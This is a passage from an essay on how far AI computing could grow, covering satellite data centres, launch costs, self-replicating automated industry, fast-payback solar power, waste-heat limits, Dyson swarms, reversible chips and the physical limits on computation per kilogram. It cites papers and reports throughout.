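Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Google's engineers estimated that each link between satellites would have to carry about 10 trillion bits per second, at least a hundred times what commercial laser links carry. The received light weakens with the square of the distance, so the engineers propose flying the satellites close together. Their example has 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. On a laboratory bench, a pair of transceivers sent 800 billion bits per second each way.

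Google also fired protons at one of its AI chips to imitate the radiation in orbit. A shielded chip would receive about 750 rad (a unit of radiation dose) in five years. The memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, and the team saw no permanent failure from the accumulated dose up to 15,000 rad. Single particles were a bigger problem, because they can change a result without warning. Such an error occurred about once every 17 rad, which in orbit would mean about nine a year for each chip. That rate hardly matters to someone asking a chatbot a question, but a training run on 100,000 chips would have an error about every 36 seconds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues left the effect on training for further study.

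Ordinary breakdowns may be the larger problem. Data centres on the ground rely on people to replace faulty parts, as *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes. In orbit, nobody replaces chips when they fail or when better ones come out. AI1's exchangeable payload lets SpaceX choose a different chip before launch, but not upgrade satellites already in orbit.

### The launch price at which orbit would win

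Sunlight in orbit costs nothing, but somebody has to launch the panels that catch it. Google's engineers compared the price of launching a kilowatt of solar-powered satellite, spread over the satellite's life, with the price of a kilowatt for a year in an American data centre. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year for a satellite like SpaceX's current Starlink models. Energy on the ground costs $570 to $3,000. The break-even price follows from

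**launch price per kilogram = yearly energy cost per kilowatt × years of life ÷ kilograms per kilowatt**

With AI1's claimed 14 kilograms per kilowatt and a life of five years, it lies between about $200 and $1,050 per kilogram. SpaceX charges roughly $1,500 per kilogram to launch on its Falcon Heavy rocket. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that the launch price had fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total mass launched. If that trend continued, the price would drop below $200 by about 2035, which would take around 180 flights a year of Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket.

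This comparison favours orbit because it weighs launch costs against energy costs alone and leaves out the cost of building the satellite. Five years of electricity for an H100 cost about a tenth as much as the chip, so even free power would save little, and a few early failures would cancel the saving. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reviewed four independent cost models and found that orbital computing would cost between one and a half and more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but SpaceX itself warned investors in its share filing that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", as reported in The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

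The better case for orbit is that computing could keep growing there after power and sites run short on the ground. A company that can't get a grid connection at any price might pay double. SpaceX told the FCC that Starship could eventually carry millions of tonnes a year and deploy computing faster than anyone could on the ground. It aims to add 100 gigawatts a year, which by Eka's account means launching about a million tonnes annually, while the whole world now launches about 3,000.

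At 100 tonnes a flight, that is 10,000 Starship launches a year. Canales counts about 145 a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and Starship had reached orbit only twice by the end of November. Those 145 flights could carry about one gigawatt of AI1 satellites, roughly the capacity of a single large site such as Colossus II. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) describes Colossus II as part of a "gigawatt-scale" cluster. SpaceX plans to launch the first satellites as early as 2028, according to Fortune (2026), though the licence requires it to launch only one by November 2033.

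Room in orbit could also become a limit. SpaceX answered its critics by calculating that the constellation would occupy 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. That is a poor measure of the danger, because satellites move at over seven kilometres per second and a dead one can drift through its neighbours' paths. In the sun-following orbits of the sample layout, more than 11,000 satellites share each ring, about four kilometres apart. The FCC accepted the company's debris plan only for orbits below 600 kilometres, where thin air soon drags dead satellites down, and the sample layout lies entirely above that. Google's engineers, however, thought terawatts of computing could fit in the sun-following band.

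Satellites wear out, and if each lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million in service. That would mean building about 550 satellites and launching a dozen Starships every day.

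## Factories and power plants that build more of themselves

Computing can keep growing at its 2025 pace for long only if the whole economy grows about 1.9-fold a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks labour is the main limit on physical production, because companies can buy more machines but nobody can manufacture the workers to run them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

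Robots that could do all the work of mines, building sites and factories would remove this limit. Factories could build the robots that work in them, and owners could use most of the output to build more factories. Computing power would grow too, since chips, buildings and power stations are also industrial products. Good and Yudkowsky described runaway growth driven by machines doing research. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who surveyed models of growth under AI, found that automating production would greatly speed up growth even without automated research, because the machines could copy themselves. Automating research alone might not have that effect.

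According to Binder, software that could do every job people do remotely could also operate machinery. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines could do skilled work long before any program could control them. The robots would also be cheap. One that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night.

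### Directed workers, robot factories, nanotechnology

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect automation to come in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones that monitor their work and give advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office staff moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a one-time gain of about tenfold.

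That looks too high. Binder's later work cites American data showing that plants near the top of their industry produce only about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Management, research, software and education, which AI could supply, explain about a third of the spread in productivity between good and bad plants.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and make more robots. American manufacturers produce output worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management could shorten this to about one year. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. As robots became cheaper to make, growth would speed up, and experience in other industries suggests the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth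 rate doubled.

The last stage is nanotechnology, machines small enough to build things atom by atom. Nobody has built such machines, so Forethought uses biology to estimate how fast they could double their numbers. Fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. But animals eat materials that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to produce computer chips.

### How fast industry can copy itself

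Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), starts from government records of what industries buy from one another. These input-output tables show, for example, how many dollars' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry uses and how quickly they wear out. If nobody consumes anything, an industry's yearly output has three uses:

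**output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use**

Suppose that an economy makes a single product. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacements, and requires 75 cents' worth of machinery. That leaves 45 cents for new machinery, so the growth rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6 a year. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, or about 14 months. For many industries at once, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix in which all of them grow together as fast as possible. Binder applied this method to 398 American industries, using tables for 2017. Each row of this table adds a condition to the rows above it:

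| Condition | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing and plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Owners have to pay for robots and computers | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Plants run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New buildings take six months to come into use and equipment takes one | 0.59 | 14 months |
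| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots and computers barely slow growth because they make up so little of the total. In the fastest-growing mix, construction and machinery account for 37 percent of output, compared with 6 percent in the United States today, while data centres account for half a percent. Building more data centres than that would slow growth. To have as much computing power as possible in ten years, an owner would do best to build mainly machines and power plants at first and switch to data centres near the end.

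A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for faster methods among those in use now or in the past. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments. An economy that doubles every year would grow a billionfold in thirty years, so cheaper machines that wear out sooner are a better choice than machines built to last that long. Some methods from 1947 become attractive again because they used more workers and less machinery. Together these changes raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months. Binder is more confident about the savings from removing offices and similar overheads than about the others.

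The source of energy matters more than the cost of robots. With those overheads gone and today's energy supply, Binder's maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, which means the economy doubles every seven months and grows 3.2-fold in a year. If everything runs on electricity from present-day solar panels, the maximum falls to 0.48, which means it doubles every 17 months and grows 1.6-fold in a year. Only the first rate exceeds the 1.9-fold yearly growth that computing needs. Neither rate accounts for construction delays or consumption.

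The solar figure is the better guide to long-run growth, because oil would run short early. Building an economy five times the size of today's would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, but only about 1,500 billion remain. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would do heavy damage to the climate.

### Four years to the first doubling

No country's economy has anything like this mix of industries. Binder modelled how American industry could rebuild itself while people went on consuming as much as before, and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Output of machinery and metals would double within months, because the country makes so little of them now compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity would take longer because it is already a large industry and expanding it takes a lot of equipment. The model assumes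 that automation is complete on the first day and that a planner directs every investment. Real investors would be slower, although they might start rebuilding industry before automation is complete.

Waiting for construction matters more in an economy that could otherwise grow very fast. Let a be the growth rate without any waiting and τ the time before a new machine comes into use. The actual growth rate λ then satisfies

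**λ = a e^(−λτ)**

A half-year wait reduces an economy's potential growth rate from 2 per year to 1.1, and from 20 per year to 3.5. Machines ten times as productive therefore produce only about three times the growth. Past a certain point, shortening the wait raises growth more than improving the machines does.

### Solar power that pays back its energy in days

Today's solar panels slow growth because they take a lot of energy to make. The energy payback time of a power system is how long it must run to produce the energy needed to build it. If that time is T years, the system can't grow faster than 1/T a year, even if all its output goes into building more of it. Most of today's power sources have a payback time of around a year, which allows a doubling about every eight months. For solar electricity, Binder's tables give a payback time of 1.6 years when all the energy that suppliers use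 is included, so a doubling takes at least 13 months.

Much of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough, so Binder designed one that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light strongly, convert sunlight to electricity, and each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre takes 4.1 million joules. In a sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and the panel converts a fifth of that, or 40 watts. At that rate, it takes about 100,000 seconds, or 1.2 days, to generate as much energy as it took to make.

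A usable system also needs cables, converters, batteries for the night and power lines. With a 1,000-kilometre line, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. The energy that went into the factories has to be paid back as well. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have made little so far, so each product has to carry a larger share of that energy. Binder expresses this as

**λ (T₀ + Bλ) = 1**

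where T₀ is the payback time without the factories and B, measured in days squared, is larger when factories take more energy to build. With T₀ at 10.4 days and B at 154, the fastest doubling time is 13 days, compared with seven if the factories cost nothing. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and start up plants makes it 16 days. Binder compared designs with and without batteries and long power lines, and added up to twelve days of waiting at every link in the supply chain. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

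These limits apply to the growth of the energy supply, and the rest of the economy could grow much more slowly. Perovskite cells of this kind are not yet in large-scale production, and a catalyst in the batteries has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Even free energy would raise the present maximum only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips may be even harder to multiply quickly. Chips matter most for computing power, and solar fields that doubled every two weeks would soon produce more electricity than the available chips could use.

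### Where growth on Earth stops

Covering all the Earth's land with Binder's panels would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 1,700 times today's electricity supply. Growing from today's level to that one would take fewer than eleven doublings, which would last about 15 years at 17 months per doubling, or less than six months at 16 days per doubling.

Some materials would run short before the land did. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run out at around 10¹⁴ watts. Manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater and probably find a recipe without caesium. Copper is a bigger problem because covering all the land with panels would take 5.3 billion tonnes, five times the known reserves and about as much as geologists expect to find anywhere. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900, compared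 with 0.5 percent today. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, but the wires have to be thicker.

Heat sets a limit for every source of energy, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with

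**ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) S))^(1/4) − 1**

Here T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature of 288 kelvins, Q is the extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the sunlight arriving from space (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Q is now 0.04 watts, while greenhouse gases trap 2.7. Warming the Earth by 6 degrees, which might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, would take a Q of about 20 watts, which means 500 times today's energy use. Three more doublings, to about 4,300 times today's energy use, would warm the Earth by 42 degrees, and it would start to lose its water.

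Fusion power would not avoid this limit, because all its heat would add to what the Earth receives from the Sun. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. It also calculates that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. That date is too early, because the paper takes the 15 percent from data centres and applies it to all energy use from the start. But boiling is also a very lenient limit. At the same growth rate, 6 degrees of warming would take about 42 years, and at Binder's solar growth rate of 0.48 a year it would take 13.

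Solar power adds less heat in principle, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a black panel that turned all its light into electricity would add only 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplied, from light the Earth would otherwise reflect. A panel that turns only a fifth of its light into electricity needs five times the area, so it adds about 1.5 watts per watt and loses this advantage. By the same formula, black panels on all the land would warm the Earth by 5 to 9 degrees, depending on whether the calculation uses the sunlight at the ground or at the top of the atmosphere. Solar power would therefore reach the limit of tolerable warming at about the same time as it ran out of land.

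A tenth of the land, one and a half times the area of Canada, would supply 6 × 10¹⁴ watts. If all of it went to data centres as efficient as today's, they could perform about 10²⁷ 8-bit operations per second, ten thousand times the present world total. With conventional chips at their efficiency limit, 200 times better than the H100, they could perform about two million times the present total. That increase is about 21 of the 66 doublings that Forethought considered possible for hardware.

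### Objections from economists

Growth models in which machines need no workers often take the form Y = AK^α, where Y is output, K is capital and A is technology. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that the growth these models predict depends entirely on α. When owners reinvest the output, α works like the exponent φ in the growth equation that Sandberg discusses, so growth stays steady only if α is exactly 1.

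This is a serious problem for forecasts of endless growth, but it matters less when the Earth has room for only about ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in capital. An increase that large would halve the growth rate if α were 0.9, and cut it to about an eighth if α were 0.7. We have good reason to expect a value near 1, because a second factory identical to the first, with the same supplies, should produce as much as the first. This reasoning fails for anything that nobody can copy, such as land, though a substitute may turn up. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses a study of the Industrial Revolution in which land rents stayed almost flat after 1750 while population, wages and capital all grew quickly. Rents probably stayed flat because coal and steam power took over work that had depended on farmland.

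The Foundation for American Innovation also expects research to yield less and less, citing an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Binder assumes no technological progress beyond the automation itself, so the calculation does not depend on research.

Other economists point to work that only people can do, or that customers want people to do. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out what happens if people keep a fraction f of all tasks and machines do the rest at almost no cost. Workers from the automated jobs can move into the remaining ones, and output rises by a factor of

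**f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)**

where ρ is a negative number that is further below zero when more of one product is a poor replacement for another. With ρ at −2, a strict assumption, output rises 32-fold if people keep a tenth of the tasks and eightfold if they keep a quarter. If no product can replace any other, the factor is 1/f, which matches Binder's remark that output could grow 20-fold if people kept one task in twenty. These are one-time gains. An eightfold rise is three doublings, after which growth would have to wait for someone to automate the remaining tasks.

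The factories also need buyers for their output. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if owners spent all their income on more factories, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder calculates the maximum growth rate from physical goods, not prices, so this argument does not change it, but lower profits would affect how much people invest. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings. Later doublings would need other buyers, such as armies or owners who want computing power for its own sake.

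Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, slow automation and AI that is too unreliable to use, and judged each unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. They define explosive growth as 30 percent a year, a doubling every 2.6 years. Taking all the objections together, they estimate about a 50 percent chance of explosive growth this century if AI learns to do most human work.

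### What people would choose

Binder's maximum rates assume that industry's owners want only growth. If they reinvested half of their output, it would double every 20 months, and so would their consumption. Voters might refuse to give up farmland or accept several degrees of warming, and governments could stop the expansion long before it covered a tenth of the land. In an essay, the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that present institutions could survive such fast growth. China grew by 10 percent a year from a low base, and the foundation compares faster growth in a rich country to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles per hour in four seconds.

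Binder expects regulation to slow the process but thinks stopping it would be very hard. A country that banned automated factories would watch its rivals build them, and if industry doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including weapons. Britain's experience lends this some support. It banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers kept taking out machines and blueprints, and the government gave up by the 1840s. A small minority could also start the process. In a simple version of Binder's model, investing 13 percent of a country's output in automated industry doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve.

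Computing power may be easier to restrict than other industry. Almost any country can make steel, but the most advanced AI chips come mainly from TSMC. An agreement among a few governments could limit the growth of computing power even while factories multiplied, at least until someone built a rival chip industry. Governments that wanted more computing power but less damage at home would have a reason to build it away from the Earth, where solar panels take nobody's land and waste heat goes straight into space.

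## A computer powered by a whole star

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of that. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a species that kept expanding might eventually surround its star with collectors and use nearly all its light. He was thinking of living space, but the same collectors could power computers. Binder's maximum growth rate for present-day solar panels is a doubling every 17 months. At that rate, industry's energy supply would grow from today's electricity supply to the Sun's whole output in about 66 years.

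The collectors would have to be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate satellites, because no single structure large enough to surround the star could survive, according to *Dust to Dust* (2026). To catch light in every direction, the satellites need orbits at every tilt, so they cross one another's paths at tens of kilometres per second. *Ground to Dust* (2025) estimates that in a complete swarm a satellite could collide with another within one orbit, or one year at the Earth's distance. The fragments would then hit other satellites until the whole swarm was dust.

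The builders could avoid this by arranging the satellites in circular belts whose tilt changes gradually with distance from the Sun, so that neighbours drift past each other slowly. In simulations from *Ground to Dust*, halving the speed at which satellites meet makes the destruction take about six times as long. Gravity and the pressure of sunlight would still disturb the belts, so someone would have to steer the satellites for as long as the swarm lasted.

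### Colder swarms erase more bits

A swarm can't store much of the energy it catches, so it has to radiate all of it into space. If it radiates outward from a sphere of radius R at temperature T, then

**L = 4πR²σT⁴**  and  **bits erased per second = L / (kT ln 2)**

where L is the Sun's output. At 300 kelvins the swarm could erase 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, and the sphere would have a radius 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 kelvins each joule pays for ten times as many erasures, but each square metre sheds only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the radius has to be a hundred times larger.

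Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, made two corrections to this division. The light the swarm emits carries away a third more entropy per joule than the division assumes, which raises the limit. Sunlight also brings in some entropy that the swarm has to get rid of, which lowers it. Together the corrections raise the total at 300 kelvins by about a quarter.

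The table is based on the simple division and the assumption that collectors, computers and radiators together weigh only 100 grams per square metre, the same as Binder's plastic-film solar panel.

| Temperature | Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | Bits erased per second | Mass | Average signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 394 K | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.4 Moons | 11 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.1 Moons | 19 minutes |
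| 100 K | 15 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.1 Earths | 3 hours |
| 30 K | 172 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 140 Earths | 32 hours |

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) estimated the usable matter in the solar system at 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms, or 28 Earths, excluding the Sun and all hydrogen and helium. At 100 grams per square metre, that is a fifth of what the 30-kelvin swarm needs, and the coldest swarm it could build would be at about 45 kelvins. Wright's example of a shell one centimetre thick needs roughly the mass of the Earth at the Earth's distance from the Sun. At that thickness, the coldest possible swarm would be at about 170 kelvins and could erase less than twice as many bits as one at 300 kelvins.

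Satellites that shade one another at random need still more material. They catch only 63 percent of the star's light if their total area equals that of a complete shell, and 95 percent if it is three times as large.

Large swarms are a poor use of matter because the number of erasures grows only with the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the mass adds 19 percent. Wright concluded that a builder should start very close to the star, where each panel catches the most light, and expand outward only when there is no more light to catch.

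The faint radiation that fills space, at about 3 kelvins, limits how cold a swarm can usefully be. Sandberg calculated that the best temperature is twice that, which would put the swarm about 4,500 times as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun. By his formula, the swarm would erase about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ bits per second (the paper prints a larger figure that doesn't follow from the formula). That is only 26 times as many as at 300 kelvins.

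### Using the same heat again

Before anyone proposed star-sized computers, futurists imagined "Jupiter brains", solid computers as large as a planet. Bradbury (1999) objected in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that something the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power. To radiate the Sun's whole output, it would have to glow at about 18,000 kelvins, three times as hot as the Sun's surface.

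Robert Bradbury's alternative was the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. It consists of several Dyson swarms, one inside another, all of them computing. As Bradbury explained in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, each layer radiates only outward, and its waste heat powers the next layer. The layers get colder and larger until the outermost is nearly as cold as the space around it.

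The same energy can do work several times because a computer doesn't use energy up. A layer at temperature T₁ that receives heat from a source at T₀ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₁/T₀ of that heat into electricity. The computers turn the electricity back into heat at T₁, so all the energy passes to the next layer as heat at a lower temperature.

Wright found that nesting layers of computers that work at the Landauer limit doesn't increase the total number of erasures they can perform. If a layer at 1,000 kelvins sits inside one at 300 kelvins, the inner layer performs 26 percent of the erasures that a single 300-kelvin layer could perform alone, and the outer layer performs the other 74 percent. The total depends only on how much entropy the light gains between the star and the outermost layer, which extra layers in between don't change. If the layers convert heat to electricity less efficiently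 than physics allows, nesting reduces the total.

Today's computers use millions of times the Landauer minimum, and how much they can compute depends on their electricity supply rather than their temperature, so nesting would help them. Wright calculated that five layers at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvins could supply 3.56 times the star's output in useful work, and infinitely many layers about 5.4 times. Most of that gain is impractical, since the 10-kelvin layer would lie about 1,500 Earth–Sun distances from the star. The two innermost layers alone would supply 1.53 times the star's output, compared with 0.95 for a single layer at 300 kelvins, and the inner one would need less than 1 percent of the outer one's area. But its chips would have to work at 1,000 kelvins, and silicon chips fail at much lower temperatures. A Matrioshka brain would therefore suit inefficient computers that can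 withstand great heat, and its advantage would disappear as they approached the Landauer limit.

### A mind that spans a star

The delays in the table matter because a fast computer can perform many steps before a signal arrives. Sandberg compared the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one of its parts takes to change state. In a human brain, the two are about equal. In a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with parts that switch in a trillionth of a second, each part could change state 6.6 × 10¹⁴ times during the average delay of 660 seconds.

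A human mind coordinates itself in a few tenths of a second. Sandberg calculated that a similar mind running at normal speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across before signal delays slowed it down. A mind a thousand times faster would have to fit within 30 kilometres. A swarm is therefore better suited to an enormous number of separate minds, or to work that splits into independent pieces, than to a single fast mind. Sandberg thought larger minds might be possible if their lowest levels worked quickly and locally while their highest levels worked slowly, much as human reflexes act before conscious thought.

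### Computing without erasing

All the totals so far count erased bits, but a computer can compute without erasing any. The AND operation loses information because three of its four inputs give the same result, 0. The Toffoli gate, which Lloyd describes, avoids this by taking three bits and returning three. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores all three bits, so no information is lost.

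A long program built from such gates soon fills its memory with leftover bits. Bennett showed in 1973 how to remove them without erasing them. The machine runs the program while recording every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state. This roughly doubles the running time and takes a great deal of memory. Bennett later found that a machine can save memory by undoing the program in stages. If the ordinary program takes T steps and S bits of memory, the reversible version takes a number of steps proportional to T and memory proportional to ST^a, where a can be any positive number, however small. If a is 0.1, a program of a trillion steps needs about 16 times the memory, ignoring constant factors. A smaller a means repeating more steps.

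A reversible computer still has to erase some information. If its memory is limited, it eventually has to clear out old results, as *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* points out. It also can't undo the input it receives from the outside world, because it can't run the outside world backwards. Correcting an error is irreversible too, because many faulty states must all become the same correct one, and each corrected bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. The chance that heat flips a bit is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. With a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 kelvins and 10⁻²¹ at 150. Cooling makes these errors much rarer, but cosmic rays cause errors at any temperature.

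The largest drawback of reversible logic is that it is slow. It saves energy only if the circuits change their voltages gradually, instead of abruptly as ordinary chips do. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) derives a lower bound on the heat per operation, which is proportional to the speed. A chip running at half speed then uses a quarter of the power, because it performs half as many operations and each one produces half the heat. FirstPrinciples, a physics website, gives the example of two such chips that together do the work of one full-speed chip with half the power.

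With a fixed supply of power, the total speed of reversible machines therefore grows with the square root of the number of chips. A hundred times as many chips, each running at a tenth of its former speed, would perform ten times as many operations. For a swarm, doubling the hardware adds 41 percent to the total speed, compared with 19 percent if the extra matter is used for colder radiators. A similar rule applies to a solid computer that can lose heat only through its surface. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) calculates that its speed grows with the square of its radius if it erases bits and with the 2.5th power if it is reversible. Making it ten times wider multiplies its speed by 100 in the first case and by 316 in the second.

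Reversible chips are still at an early stage. Hannah Earley, who calculated the precise relationship between heat and speed (Quanta Magazine, 2025), co-founded Vaire Computing in London to build them. In August 2025 the company tested Ice River, a chip whose built-in power supply swings the voltage up and down like a pendulum and recovers part of the energy. It used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Ordinary AI chips improve by about that much every year. Vaire also kept the logic simple, using little more than adders and shift registers, Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*). In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proofs of concept.

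Slow chips also make little financial sense at present prices. At the H100's 2023 price, buying a second chip to halve the power bill would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500 over five years. The trade makes sense only where power is scarce and chips are cheap, which might be the case around a star whose light was already all in use.

### One kilogram at the limit

The Landauer limit restricts how many bits a computer can erase for each joule it turns into heat. Lloyd's maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of matter instead restricts how fast a computer can run, given the energy it contains, even if it never turns any of that energy into heat.

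Behind it is a theorem by the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

**t = πħ / 2E**

to change from one distinguishable state to another. A system with one exact energy never changes in any way that a measurement could detect. Change requires a mixture of energies, whose components oscillate at different rates and drift out of step. In an equal mixture of energies 0 and 2E, the two components are exactly opposed after time t, and the bit has flipped. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ operations per second. Lloyd noted that experimental quantum computers of the 1990s already flipped bits as fast as the theorem permits. They were slow only because they put so little energy into each bit.

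A computer can use all the energy in a kilogram of matter, mc² or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, only if none of it remains as the mass of atoms. Converting the matter to radiation also increases memory, because the number of bits depends on how many states the energy can take, and it has far more possible states as radiation than as a solid. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram's worth of energy, confined to one litre as radiation, could store 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Its temperature would be about 590 million kelvins, and it would contain as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases. Lloyd compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to contain or program such a computer.

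The computer's energy fixes its total number of operations per second, so the more bits it has, the fewer operations it can perform on each. In the one-litre version, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Spreading the same energy over 10,000 litres would give ten times as many bits, each flipping a tenth as often. Compressing the computer has the opposite effect. At the extreme, the kilogram becomes a black hole far smaller than a proton, with only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits but the same total speed. The one-litre version suits work that splits into many parallel parts, because a signal takes as long to cross it as a bit takes to flip ten billion times. In the black hole, a signal crosses in about the time a bit takes to flip once, which suits work where each step depends on the last. Physicists don't yet know whether anyone could get an answer out of a black hole.

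Errors would make the full speed impractical even if someone could control the explosion. Lloyd estimated that the one-kilogram, one-litre computer could remove its errors only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Removing errors at that rate would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

The limit is lower for solid matter, because flipping a bit more than about 10¹⁵ times per second takes as much energy as breaking a chemical bond. With one bit on each of the 10²⁵ or so atomic nuclei in a kilogram, that allows about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If every operation erased a bit at 300 kelvins, 13,000 tonnes of this material would use all the Sun's power. The solar system has about 10¹⁹ times that much usable matter, so a computer made of all of it could run at full speed only if no more than about one operation in 10¹⁹ erased anything. Power and heat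 would limit computing around a star long before matter reached its maximum speed.

### How far today's chips have to go

The next table compares these limits with the H100, which weighs roughly a kilogram and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The table counts each 8-bit operation as a thousand logical operations.

| Limit | What physics allows | H100 | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips, 16-bit operations per joule | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 200-fold |
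| Landauer limit at 300 K, 16-bit operations per joule | 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 4 million to 15 million-fold |
| Solid matter, logical operations per second per kilogram | 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²¹-fold |
| Lloyd's limit, logical operations per second per kilogram | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10³²-fold |
| Memory in solid matter, bits per kilogram | 10²⁵ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 10¹³-fold |
| Memory at Lloyd's limit, bits per kilogram | 2 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁹-fold |

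Only the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated comes from technology that manufacturers already use. Even without that gain, in data centres as efficient as today's, the Sun's output would support about 1.5 × 10³⁹ 8-bit operations per second, 10¹⁶ times the present world total. Conventional chips at their efficiency limit would raise that to 3 × 10⁴¹. At the Landauer limit and 300 kelvins, with ten erased bits per operation as Forethought assumed, the figure is about 10⁴⁶, which is 10²³ times the present total, or 77 doublings. Computing power would reach that level in about 56 years if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

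## Settling every galaxy that can be reached

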